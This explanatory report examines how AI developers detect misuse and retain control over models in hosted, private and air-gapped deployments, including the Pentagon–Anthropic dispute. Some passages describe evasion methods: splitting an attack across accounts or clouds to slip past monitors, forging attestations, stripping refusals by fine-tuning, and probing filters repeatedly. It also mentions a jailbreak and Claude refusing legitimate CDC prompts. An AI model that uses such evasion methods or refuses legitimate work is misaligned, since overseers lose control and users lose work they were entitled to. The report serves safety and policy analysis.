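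Anthropic sends its flags directly to the customer as what it calls Safety Cases. These contain no prompts or answers, and the customer can feed them into its existing security software. (Elsewhere in AI, a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe.) Customers asked to receive the flags directly because rules on legal privilege or drug safety, for example, may limit who can see the records, and their own staff already have the necessary training and clearance.

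Anthropic's announcement leaves open whether the company also receives some version of these flags. Even under zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy, but those results would help little against an attack made of requests that each look innocent. On Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment, so Anthropic has even less access to the evidence.

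Anthropic's arrangement may work better than OpenAI's if the customer is honest, because the people who receive the full alert know what their colleagues are supposed to be doing, and no outsider has to act on only the alert's category and severity. It is worse if the customer is the attacker. A group posing as a security firm would receive its own alerts and learn which behaviour had set them off, whereas under OpenAI's arrangement, OpenAI would at least know that the customer had triggered a serious alert. Both companies reduce this risk by offering their systems only to eligible customers.

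An honest customer still has to investigate possible misuse. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security teams that they now have to staff the alert queue. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, similarly says of OpenAI's system that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it.

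### One attack in five parts

Suppose a group wants to disable a payments network and has stolen the passwords of five employees at one software company. The group sends one request from each account.

| Account | Request | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Summarise known flaws in a brand of payment server | Planning security updates |
| B | Explain how administrators reach such servers remotely | Setting up home working |
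| C | List what common security products record | Choosing a product |
| D | Write a script to install a program on 500 machines | Routine maintenance |
| E | Write a script to wipe disks beyond recovery | Recycling old computers |

A filter that reads one request at a time would probably not flag any of these, unless it were too strict for the company's programmers to tolerate.

Linking the requests makes the evidence much stronger. Suppose the odds that any given set of accounts is part of an attack are one to a million, and that each of the five requests is ten times as common among attackers as among other users. After one request, the odds are 1 to 100,000, too low to justify a reviewer's time. If the requests are independent evidence, all five together multiply the original odds by 10^5, which makes them 1 to 10. About one in eleven sets of accounts that made all five requests would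 then be a real attack, which is often enough to make them well worth investigating.

The software first has to link the five accounts, perhaps by finding that they mention the same server or log in from the same unfamiliar network. It also needs all five requests at once. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic does not disclose the length of its rolling window. If the window were 30 days and the group sent a request every 20 days, it would never hold more than two of the five.

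Sampling could cause the same difficulty. OpenAI can also require some customers to use a version in which it stores the encrypted records itself. The rules for that version let OpenAI retain flagged content and a sample of requests, but OpenAI doesn't give the sample's size. If it kept one request in ten, and the software flagged none of the five parts, the chance of having at least two of them to compare would be about 8%.

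#### Five hosted customers

Suppose the stolen accounts belong to five companies that use the same hosted model. If the developer stores every company's records, as Anthropic did for its direct customers under the June rule, it can search for links between companies. If each company has its own store, the software must either read all five stores together or carry information from one to another. Anthropic and OpenAI both mention patterns across accounts, but their announcements don't make clear whether the software can combine one customer's records with another's, which a customer might well object to.

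The attackers could also divide the work between cloud companies. Amazon would then hold the records of some requests and Google the rest, and neither would share its records with the other or with Anthropic.

#### Five private customers

Finally, suppose each of the five companies runs its own copy of a Cohere model on its own premises. Each has at most one slightly odd request in its logs, and would be right to ignore it. Cohere has none of these logs. Even a duty to report alerts would not help, because no request was suspicious enough to cause one. To detect the misuse, the companies would have to share information about requests that looked harmless, such as a numerical score for each request, and many of them bought private deployment to avoid sharing that kind of information.

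In one respect, this example makes private deployment look better than it is, because it assumes that all five customers are honest and keep logs. An attacker with its own copy of the model would have no reason to split the task. It could send all five requests from one account or ask for the whole attack at once.

### Cohere's encrypted Model Vault

On 16 September 2026, two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Cohere added an encrypted version of Model Vault, its hosted service with dedicated servers for each customer. It uses confidential computing, which protects data while it is being processed, when ordinary encryption does not.

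Companies routinely encrypt data on disks and as it crosses a network. But to process a prompt, a computer normally has to decrypt it into memory, where the operating system and anyone with enough privileges on the machine can read it. Confidential computing keeps that memory encrypted too. The processor sets aside a protected virtual machine, a software version of a separate computer, and decrypts data only for the programs inside it. According to Kerner, Cohere uses Intel or AMD processors for this, together with Nvidia graphics chips that have a similar protected mode. The data also stays encrypted as it moves between the two kinds of chip.

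Customers need a way to check that their data is really going to such a machine, which is the purpose of attestation. In general terms, it works like this:

1. When the protected machine starts, the hardware computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, of the software it has loaded. Changing even one character of the software gives a different hash.
2. The hardware signs the hash with a secret key that belongs to the chip, so nobody can forge the report without that key.
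3. The customer, or a service it trusts, compares the hash with the one for the approved software. For Model Vault, Intel runs a service that holds the approved values.
4. If they match, the customer can send its encrypted prompt. If they don't, it should refuse.

Cohere's director of serving inference, Manoj Govindassamy, told VentureBeat that "no one, including Cohere, the cloud provider or the cluster operator" can access customer data. He said every answer comes with an attestation report. Kerner found it unclear whether the machine is checked again for each request or only when it starts. This could matter for a machine that runs for months, because a check made at startup is weaker evidence of what software it is running later.

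A more basic limit of attestation is that it identifies the software but does not show that it behaves well. A program that copied every prompt to a competitor would pass the check if somebody had registered its hash as approved. Cohere plans to publish all of its serving software so that independent auditors can confirm it does not log, export or leak data. Until then, customers can verify that they are using Cohere's approved program but have to trust Cohere about what it does.

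#### Does anything inside look for misuse?

Cohere does not appear to have announced any misuse check that runs inside the encrypted service. Without one, Cohere depends on others to report misuse, as it does in private deployment. As the host, however, it could still shut the service down.

The hardware would allow Cohere to run a misuse classifier next to the model, inside the protected machine, and let only an alert's category and severity leave. Attestation would let the customer verify that nothing else gets out and let Cohere verify that the classifier is running.

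*Improving Safety with Privacy*, by OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali, argues for this general approach, using encryption, confidential computing and attestation to support safety checks without giving staff routine access to customer data. It also lists remaining problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates can bring privacy and safety into conflict. Attackers change their methods, so a developer may want to improve its classifier every week, but each new version has a new hash, and a careful customer will want to inspect the software before approving it.

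Cohere would also have to qualify its privacy promise. Even a two-word alert would send out some information about what a customer had typed, and Cohere sells the service to people who don't want any of that information to leave their systems.

### What a disconnected deployment would need

In Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems, a customer that blocked the check could lose access to the model, because someone else runs it. In a private, air-gapped deployment, the model, the records and any check would all be on machines the customer controls. The method would need several additions to work there.

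The developer would have to send customers the detection software along with the model. Amazon and Google already run Anthropic's safeguards on their own clouds, so such software can work outside the developer's servers. But Amazon and Google are large partners with reputations to protect. If a developer sent the software to hundreds of customers, a dishonest customer could privately test requests against it until they found a set that raised no alert. The classifiers that Cohere's competitors already supply could be a starting point, but they check one piece of content at a time and would need additional software to compare requests over days or weeks.

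Storing the records should be easy by comparison. If a company's staff send a million requests a month, and each request and its answer together average 20 kilobytes of text, a month's records take up 20 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Long-running agents would produce much more, but any company that can afford the chips to run the model can also pay for the storage. It is harder to record which person sent each request and to prevent an administrator from deleting the evidence.

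The developer would also need proof that the check was running. Attestation could provide this if the customer used suitable chips and the developer received the reports. However, the customer could run the approved system to satisfy the developer while running a second copy of the model, without the check, on another machine. The attestation would not cover that machine, so this part of the scheme depends on stopping the customer from using the weights elsewhere.

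The alert must also reach the developer. On an air-gapped system, somebody could copy a signed report onto a disk once a month and send it to the developer, who would have reason to ask questions if it failed to arrive. But an alert would wait 15 days on average, and up to 30. Anthropic took ten days to map the whole espionage campaign, so a monthly report would often arrive after an operation of that kind had finished. A defence ministry might also refuse to send even the category and severity of an alert because it considered them secret.

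To spot an attack spread over several customers, someone would have to combine their information. Banks might be more willing to share theirs with an industry body than with a developer. The Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks, helped design Anthropic's system. It could in principle collect scores from banks that run private models and look for links between the scores. This would cover only one industry in one country, and the center would need scores for ordinary-looking requests as well as alerts.

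Even with all of this in place, a developer that received a serious alert from a private customer would have to ask that customer to stop.

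## Can a developer keep technical control of a model on the customer's hardware?

The developer would not need to ask the customer if the software it shipped could enforce its decision. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) examines how far this could work. Structured access means letting people use a model without giving them enough information to copy or change it. It requires limits on use, such as who may use the model and for what, and protection against modification, because a user who can retrain the model or delete code can remove those limits.

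Shevlane doubted that a developer could get the same result by holding back part of the information. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot, DialoGPT, produced offensive answers, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. People who found substitute code online could run the full chatbot, and no one else could use it.

For models on users' own hardware, Shevlane thought a developer could supply the model only to selected users, require a licence key and put a time limit on the licence. These methods would probably be less secure than hosting, and the developer still could not directly monitor how people used the model. Shevlane called the effort "an uphill struggle" but accepted that some systems have to run locally, such as self-driving cars, which cannot count on an internet connection.

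The paper also lists three early ways to protect the model itself:

- train a smaller, simpler model on its answers, which hides the original's structure and is harder to fine-tune;
- add weights that make no difference in normal use but ruin the model's performance if anyone changes them;
- train the model to work well only with a secret key, which trusted hardware can store.

All three require the developer to alter the model. Chipmakers have since made it possible to protect the memory that an unaltered model runs in.

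### Encrypting the weights

Nvidia's H100 was its first graphics chip with a protected mode, and its B200 has one too. Cohere lists both chips as suitable for Command A+, so some private customers may already own the hardware they need.

1. The developer encrypts the weights, sends them to the customer and keeps the key.
2. The customer starts a protected virtual machine, and the hardware produces an attestation, its signed report of the software running there.
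3. The developer's server checks the report. If the software is on the approved list, the server sends the key in a form that only the protected machine can read.
4. The protected machine decrypts the weights in its own encrypted memory. Staff can send prompts and receive answers, but the customer's administrators cannot read the weights.

A customer could still copy the encrypted file to another machine, but the file would be useless there without the key. The customer also couldn't fine-tune the model with its own tools. If the customer needed to adapt the model, the developer could supply fine-tuning tools that run inside the protected machine and test, before anyone uses the new version, whether it still refuses the requests the original refused.

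Encryption also protects honest customers from theft. A hacker who copied the files from a hospital's server could not use them, and the employee who leaked Miqu could have uploaded only an encrypted file. Without encryption, a developer with hundreds of private customers is exposed to theft from whichever one has the weakest security.

The main weakness of confidential computing in private deployment is that the customer has physical access to the hardware. Cloud companies sell the technology mostly to reassure customers whose data sits in someone else's guarded data centre. In private deployment, the people the developer wants to keep out may be able to open the server. *TEE.fail* (2025), by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix, showed that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from Intel's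 and AMD's protected machines. An attacker can use those keys to forge attestations, and the developer's server would then send the decryption key to an unprotected machine. Intel and AMD treat such physical attacks as outside what their protections cover.

A bank is unlikely to attack its own servers to steal a language model, but an intelligence agency that had bought the model through a front company might well do so.

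Encryption also cannot stop what Shevlane calls model stealing, in which a user trains a new model on the old one's answers, because the answers have to leave the protected machine to be useful. A developer that hosts the model can cap the number of requests, but on a customer's hardware the cap would have to be part of the approved software.

### Licences that expire

Once the protected machine has the key, it can keep running the model even after the developer withdraws permission. An expiring licence limits how long this can continue. The approved software checks for a licence signed by the developer and stops answering when the licence expires. In an air-gapped system, someone can bring in each new licence on a disk. Cohere's existing licence key controls only downloads.

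The check has to be inside the protected machine, or a competent programmer could delete it. It also needs a clock that the customer cannot set back, which is hard to provide without an outside connection. The software could instead count the tokens it produces and stop after, say, 500 million. But a customer might reset the count by restoring an earlier saved copy of the machine, so the count has to be kept in hardware that can only increase it.

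#### How long a faulty model keeps running

If a developer issues 90-day licences and has no remote shut-off, a model with a dangerous fault keeps running until the customer's current licence expires, even if the developer refuses every renewal. If the developer finds the fault at a random point in the licence term, the model runs for another 45 days on average, with a two-in-three chance of running for more than 30 days.

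When a developer has many customers, the time until the last copy stops matters more than the average time. If 100 customers have licences that started on unrelated dates, each copy still runs for an average of 45 days, but the last one is expected to stop after 90 × 100/101, or about 89 days.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says a central system can stop the output of one of the company's internal jobs within 35 seconds of a halt order. Forty-five days is about 111,000 times as long. Neither figure includes the time needed to discover the fault and decide how to respond. OpenAI's figure also applies to its own computers and doesn't show how quickly it could stop a model for customers.

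Shorter licences would reduce the delay but make customers depend more on the developer. If renewal fails because of a technical problem, a hospital could lose its assistant in the middle of a shift. A developer would probably allow a grace period for that reason, and the grace period adds directly to the delay:

average delay = licence length ÷ 2 + grace period

If a developer decides not to renew a 90-day licence with a 14-day grace period, the model keeps running for an average of 59 days. With a one-day licence and a seven-day grace period, the average is 7.5 days, and nearly all of that is the grace period. The one-day licence would suit a bank with a reliable connection, but a ministry with an air-gapped system would need someone to bring in a new licence on disk every day.

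### Records that reveal tampering

In the earlier example of a bank employee who asks for attack code, an audit could fail because an administrator had deleted the logs. Cryptography can make such a deletion obvious. The software adds to each log entry a hash, or short fingerprint, of the previous entry, so every entry depends on all the earlier ones.

Suppose the bank logs 1,000 requests on Monday and sends Cohere only the final hash, which reveals nothing useful about the prompts. On Tuesday an administrator deletes entry 412. When an auditor later recalculates the chain, every hash after that point changes, so the last one no longer matches the one Cohere holds. The administrator could avoid detection by rewriting the log before the bank sent Monday's hash. The protected machine can prevent that by signing each entry as it writes it, with a key the administrator cannot use.

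These records would make an audit much more useful, but they don't prevent misuse of the model, and someone still has to read them. A customer could also destroy the whole log, which would look suspicious but might not breach the standard contracts.

### Filters inside the protected machine

Shevlane suggested pairing a text-writing model with a second model that checks its answers and blocks some. Customers can already do this with IBM's Granite Guardian or Mistral's Shieldstral, but they can turn these filters off. If the developer put the filter in the protected machine with the encrypted weights, no answer could leave without passing the filter, even one the customer's managers wanted.

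A filter the customer cannot change will sometimes block legitimate work. If it blocked a hospital toxicologist's question about how a poison acts, the toxicologist would have to wait for the developer to fix an error that the hospital's IT staff could otherwise have fixed in minutes. The developer could prepare different versions of the filter for different customers, such as one that is less strict about virology for a vaccine maker whose identity and purpose the developer has checked.

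The filter will also become less effective as people find ways around it. Expiring licences can help, because the developer can make each renewal work only with the latest version. Under 90-day licences, customers who wanted to keep using the model would then have to install any fix within 90 days of its release.

Repeated attempts are harder to deal with, because a customer can try request after request until one gets through, without the developer seeing the failures. The protected machine could count blocked requests and lock itself after too many. But a badly adjusted filter would then lock out innocent customers, and a customer whose machine is air-gapped might wait days for someone to bring the unlocking code.

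### Safeguards in the weights

If the customer can read the weights, the licence check and the filter offer little protection, because the customer can run the model with other software. That leaves only the safeguards the developer trained into the model.

Refusals are the most common safeguard of this kind, but studies since 2023 have repeatedly found that a modest amount of further training can remove them, and that fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken them by accident. Researchers have tried to train refusals that resist this. Qi, Wei and colleagues retested two such methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) and found that small changes to the test conditions could make the protection fail. They warned that a safeguard's durability is easy to overestimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence chaired by Yoshua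 Bengio, still described the safeguards of open-weight models as easier to remove than those of hosted ones.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to last longer than training a model to refuse, because a model that refuses still has the knowledge and one that never saw the material has to be taught it. Shevlane proposed training models so that they never learn certain dangerous abilities, but the example available in 2022 was crude. OpenAI had at first released only smaller versions of GPT-2, which were worse at everything.

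*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, tested a more selective version. The team trained several models from scratch, filtering material related to biological threats out of the data for some of them, and then tried to restore the missing knowledge through further training. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier protections, with no noticeable loss of general ability. The same year, Anthropic researchers reported a smaller benefit from filtering out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filtering reduced their model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by about a third.

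Developers have several reasons not to rely on filtering alone. The *Deep Ignorance* models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so connecting a filtered model to a laboratory's private documents might give it much of the knowledge the developer tried to keep out. The models were also small, with about 7 billion weights, and larger ones might work out more of the missing information. Filtering is probably harder for cyberattacks than for biology, because repairing a security flaw takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting one. Developers also have to filter before training, so they cannot add this protection to a model that customers already have.

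### Claude in the customer's data centre

Anthropic and OpenAI now have models on customers' premises under an arrangement that avoids many of these problems, because the customer doesn't operate the machines. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations expand their* (2026) announced on 2 December that customers could run Claude in their own data centres through AWS AI Factories. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are becoming available the same way.

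The customer provides the building, electricity and cooling. AWS installs the chips, storage and network, usually within three to six months after the building is ready, and the customer's programs reach the models through Amazon Bedrock. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) names the Turkish bank Akbank as an early adopter. Customers can choose among Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. *Claude on-premises* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that access to the Fable models depends on the country.

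#### Who controls the machines and the weights

AWS says only its personnel may operate an AI Factory's hardware and services, although customers can ask for local staff with a particular nationality or security clearance. An AI Factory is therefore closer to hosted deployment in the customer's building than to private deployment.

AWS says the models run entirely within the customer's data centre, so a usable copy of the weights must be there. Cornelißen found no statement about who owns that copy, and nobody has suggested that the customer may keep it or take it elsewhere.

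Anthropic appears to have insisted on protecting the weights. Amazon says AWS meets security requirements that Anthropic set, but the announcement does not list them. Сизов (2026), in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*, reports that Amazon cites its new Nitro v7 hardware as one reason Anthropic allowed Claude on customers' premises for the first time. Nitro isolates each customer's work, and AWS says its staff cannot log in to the machines or read their memory. AWS advertises this as protection for customers' data, but it would also protect Anthropic's weights if the customer's staff cannot get in either. Cornelißen found no independent test of these claims, and the customer still controls physical access to the machines.

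#### Can it run without a connection?

Each AI Factory connects to a parent Region, one of the areas AWS divides its public cloud into, and customers manage it through that Region's usual tools. Prompts and answers stay in the building unless the customer links other services. Neither AWS nor Anthropic has described a fully disconnected version.

AWS's public description does not cover what happens to a model if the link fails. If Claude keeps working without the link, a customer could unplug the cable and ignore a remote order to stop, at least until its permissions ran out. If the model needs the Region to answer, unplugging the cable would shut the model down.

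#### What monitoring and shut-off remain

Amazon says model providers have no access to customers' content, so Anthropic cannot read the requests as it could when it caught the espionage group. AWS or the customer would have to do any monitoring.

AWS runs automated abuse checks on Bedrock traffic in its ordinary cloud. For some models, the developer also requires human review by Amazon as a condition of access, according to AWS's *Data retention*. AWS does not share the reviewed content with the developer.

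AWS and Anthropic have not said whether any of this applies inside an AI Factory. Human review would be hard to reconcile with AWS's promise that nobody, including AWS, can access a customer's work there. Automated checks would fit that promise better, since software could scan prompts inside the isolated machines and send out only an alert.

Suppose the bank employee from the earlier example asks for code to attack a payments network, using Claude in an AI Factory in the bank's basement. AWS or the bank could learn of the request if automated checks run there. Otherwise, only the bank's own logs might reveal it, as in private deployment. Once AWS knew, it would have far more power to intervene than Cohere would. It runs the service and decides with Anthropic which models to offer, so it could presumably suspend the bank or withdraw Claude without the bank's cooperation. Neither AWS nor Anthropic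 has published an emergency procedure for doing this or a figure comparable to OpenAI's 35 seconds.

### Gemini without a connection

Google went further in one respect more than a year earlier, when it began offering its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud in 2025. This version of its cloud runs in the customer's data centre. An air-gapped edition needs no connection to Google or the internet. Google or a partner company can operate the machines for the customer.

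When Google announced the plan in April 2025, Nvidia said confidential computing on its Blackwell chips would protect the customer's prompts and guard the model against unauthorised access or tampering. A developer can therefore let a closed model run on disconnected hardware without giving the customer unprotected weights, though physical attacks remain a concern.

Google gives up remote control of the air-gapped edition, so it cannot see a dangerous request or send a command to stop the model. Unless the installed software has an expiry date, Google would have to rely on whoever operates the machines to stop the model. This is easier if the operators are Google's own staff or a partner it trusts.

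| | Cohere, customer's premises | Claude in AWS AI Factories | Gemini, air-gapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who operates the hardware | The customer | AWS staff only | Google or a partner |
| The weights | In containers the customer can copy | On isolated machines run by AWS; ownership undisclosed | On chips with confidential computing |
| Outside connection | None needed | A link to AWS's public cloud | None needed |
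| What the developer sees | Nothing, unless the customer shares it | No customer content | Nothing while disconnected |
| Stopping an installed model | Only the customer can | AWS probably can; no published procedure | Whoever operates the machines can |

### What Cohere, Mistral and IBM use

Cohere, Mistral and IBM all train some safeguards into their models. None of them is known to give private customers encrypted weights that can be decrypted only on attested hardware, or a licence that stops an installed model when the licence expires.

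Cohere has most of what it would need to keep technical control of its models on customers' hardware. Its reseller licence lets it build such controls into the software, and it already uses confidential computing in Model Vault to keep itself from reading customers' prompts. In a private deployment, it could use the same technology to keep customers from copying its weights.

Mistral's watermarks can help trace a leak but cannot prevent one. IBM has cryptographically signed its Granite models since version 4.0, released in October 2025, so that customers can check that they downloaded a genuine, unaltered copy. The signature does not stop customers from changing the model afterwards.

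The companies also have a commercial reason not to go further. Anyone can download Command A+, Mistral Large 4 and IBM's Granite models, so encrypting a customer's copy would inconvenience the customer without keeping the weights secret. Technical control makes sense only for models that a developer has not released publicly, such as Cohere's Rerank 5 or the confidential models covered by Mistral's terms. Even for those, the developer would have to persuade customers who bought private deployment for its independence to accept software that the developer can disable.

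## Should a developer be able to switch off a customer's model?

Two events in 2026 gave customers reason to consider this question. In March, the US Department of Defense declared Anthropic a security risk, partly because officials feared the company could interfere with Claude during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it had no way to do this. In June, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic withdrew them. Anthropic could switch off only the models it hosted, not those it had handed over to customers.

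### Claude on the Pentagon's networks

The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic supplies it through partner companies. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets by itself. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two bans.

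On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive then asked someone at Palantir, the software company that supplied Claude to the military, whether the raid had involved Claude (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*). The official thought the question implied disapproval. Anthropic denied the account and said it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners.

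It is still unclear what the executive said. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that press reports Anthropic itself submitted as evidence described the company raising concerns with Palantir, and that Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. But the Pentagon did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the military from using Claude, or dispute that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told officials the company had no objection to that use.

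Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, nevertheless treated the question as a warning. In a memo dated 2 March, he wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The next day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon then gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

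#### What Anthropic could control

In its court filings that spring, Anthropic denied that it could do what Michael feared. Newsday reported in April that the company had told an appeals court it could not manipulate Claude inside classified military networks. Judge Rita Lin examined the evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and found the following undisputed:

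- Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor and cannot access, alter or shut it down afterwards.
- Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts.
- A monitoring tool gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything.
- To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before anyone uses it.
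- The two remaining bans exist only in the contract, and Anthropic has no technical way to enforce them.

Anthropic was therefore in much the same position as Cohere when a bank runs Cohere's model in its own basement.

The findings apply only to models on the Pentagon's systems. In the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, so the findings do not mean that Anthropic is unable to see an ordinary business customer's prompts or cut the customer off.

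The evidence for Anthropic's claim is fairly good. The Pentagon controlled the machines and had a strong motive to prove Anthropic wrong, yet its lawyers backed away from the argument that Anthropic had a back door. However, Judge Lin relied on written statements that the government had not rebutted, and no independent expert has publicly reported inspecting the systems.

### Two courts reach different answers

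Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August, Judge Lin set aside the one challenged in her court. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only its claim that it could not trust the company.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). The law in Judge Lin's case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the law before the appeals court covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product in order to "deny" its function. The majority held that good intentions made no difference, since the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot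 Mutiny).

Without needing to find that Anthropic had a remote switch, the majority reasoned that Anthropic decides how each new version of Claude will behave, and that the Pentagon needs new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Judge Gregory Katsas had already made this point at the hearing in May. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), he said it didn't matter whether the court considered the current model or the one the Pentagon would need three months later.

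The majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, in which the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

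On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

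The majority's reasoning could apply to almost any private deployment. A defence ministry that runs a Cohere model on its own servers can keep it for as long as it likes, but it depends on Cohere for the next one. That is much milder than being subject to a remote switch. The ministry can test the new model for months and keep the old one if it dislikes the result, whereas a switch could leave it without a model in the middle of an operation.

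### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline to accept the Pentagon's terms ran out. OpenAI argued in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its limits would be easier to enforce than Anthropic's because OpenAI would keep more control after deployment.

The agreement covers classified systems but allows only cloud deployment. OpenAI will not put models on "edge devices" (computers in the field, such as those inside a drone). It runs its own safety software and can update the classifiers that check for forbidden uses. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI says it can end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

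OpenAI's contract meets the Pentagon's main demand by allowing use for "all lawful purposes". It also forbids the Pentagon to use the models to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. An addition on 2 March forbids intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and OpenAI says intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement.

| | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems | OpenAI under its agreement | Commercial Claude |
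|---|---|---|---|
| Sees how the customer uses the model | No | OpenAI's classifiers check use; what its staff can read is not public | Yes, with exceptions for some customers |
| Can block a request | Only through refusals trained into the model | Probably, through its safety software | Yes |
| Can switch the model off | No | It can end the contract; no technical procedure is public | Yes |
| Evidence | Facts the government did not dispute in court | OpenAI's own account | The June 2026 withdrawal |

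#### What outsiders can check

OpenAI says its contract holds the Pentagon to today's rules on surveillance and weapons even if the government later loosens them. It has published only some of the contract's clauses. In those, only the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has a version date, 25 January 2023, so the claim is harder for outsiders to confirm for the other rules.

The technical claims are even harder to check because the systems are classified. Outsiders cannot tell whether the classifiers are running, how much misuse they miss, or what happens after an alert. OpenAI's cleared staff may know, but they could not discuss it publicly. Amodei reportedly dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later became evidence in the California case. He runs a competitor and had just lost the Pentagon's business, so his opinion is not independent evidence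 either.

Cloud-only deployment makes fully autonomous weapons less practical, because an enemy can jam the radio link they would rely on, but it probably doesn't rule them out. OpenAI is confident that it does, saying such weapons would need a model on the device. But a drone with a reliable radio link could send images to a model in a data centre and receive instructions back.

The Pentagon's treatment of the two companies is hard to reconcile with a fear of outside interference. OpenAI can change the safety software around its model while the Pentagon is using it, whereas Anthropic could change nothing. If the Pentagon feared that a supplier might "deny" the function of a product, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more. The Pentagon seems to have cared most about getting the contract terms it wanted from a supplier it trusted.

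### Contracts for "any lawful use"

Hegseth had already made those terms general policy. In a 9 January memo, he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Axios reported that the Pentagon was pressing four leading laboratories to accept this standard for unclassified as well as classified work.

Such a clause removes most of the reasons for using an off switch, though it does not forbid a developer to build one. The developer could no longer object to a lawful operation it considered reckless. It might still act against illegal use or a dangerous fault, depending on the rest of the contract. Under an arrangement like Claude Gov's, however, it could not see illegal use and would have no switch to stop it.

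There is a reasonable case for the clause. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military faces too much uncertainty if a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the government in the appeal. A commander planning a rescue needs to know beforehand whether the software will work, and a private company has no democratic mandate to decide which missions go ahead.

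In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers and negotiate its terms. Amodei argued for keeping limits by telling officials that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, requiring use to be "lawful" only weakly limits what a government may do with AI.

The clause makes less difference to catastrophic misuse by an individual. Making a biological weapon is illegal, so the contract would not allow a Pentagon employee to try it even without extra restrictions.

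### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic didn't have the switch at issue in its dispute with the Pentagon, but it did have one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On Friday 12 June, it shut off access to both newly released models after the Trump administration placed export controls on them (Masnick, 2026). The models became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

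A jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, prompted the government's action. Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted the government. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, traces the events to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

This sequence supports the case for a switch. Someone outside Anthropic found a weakness in a very capable model, and Anthropic could then withdraw the model from everyone who might exploit that weakness. If Anthropic had shipped the weights to private customers, it could only have asked each of them to stop using the model.

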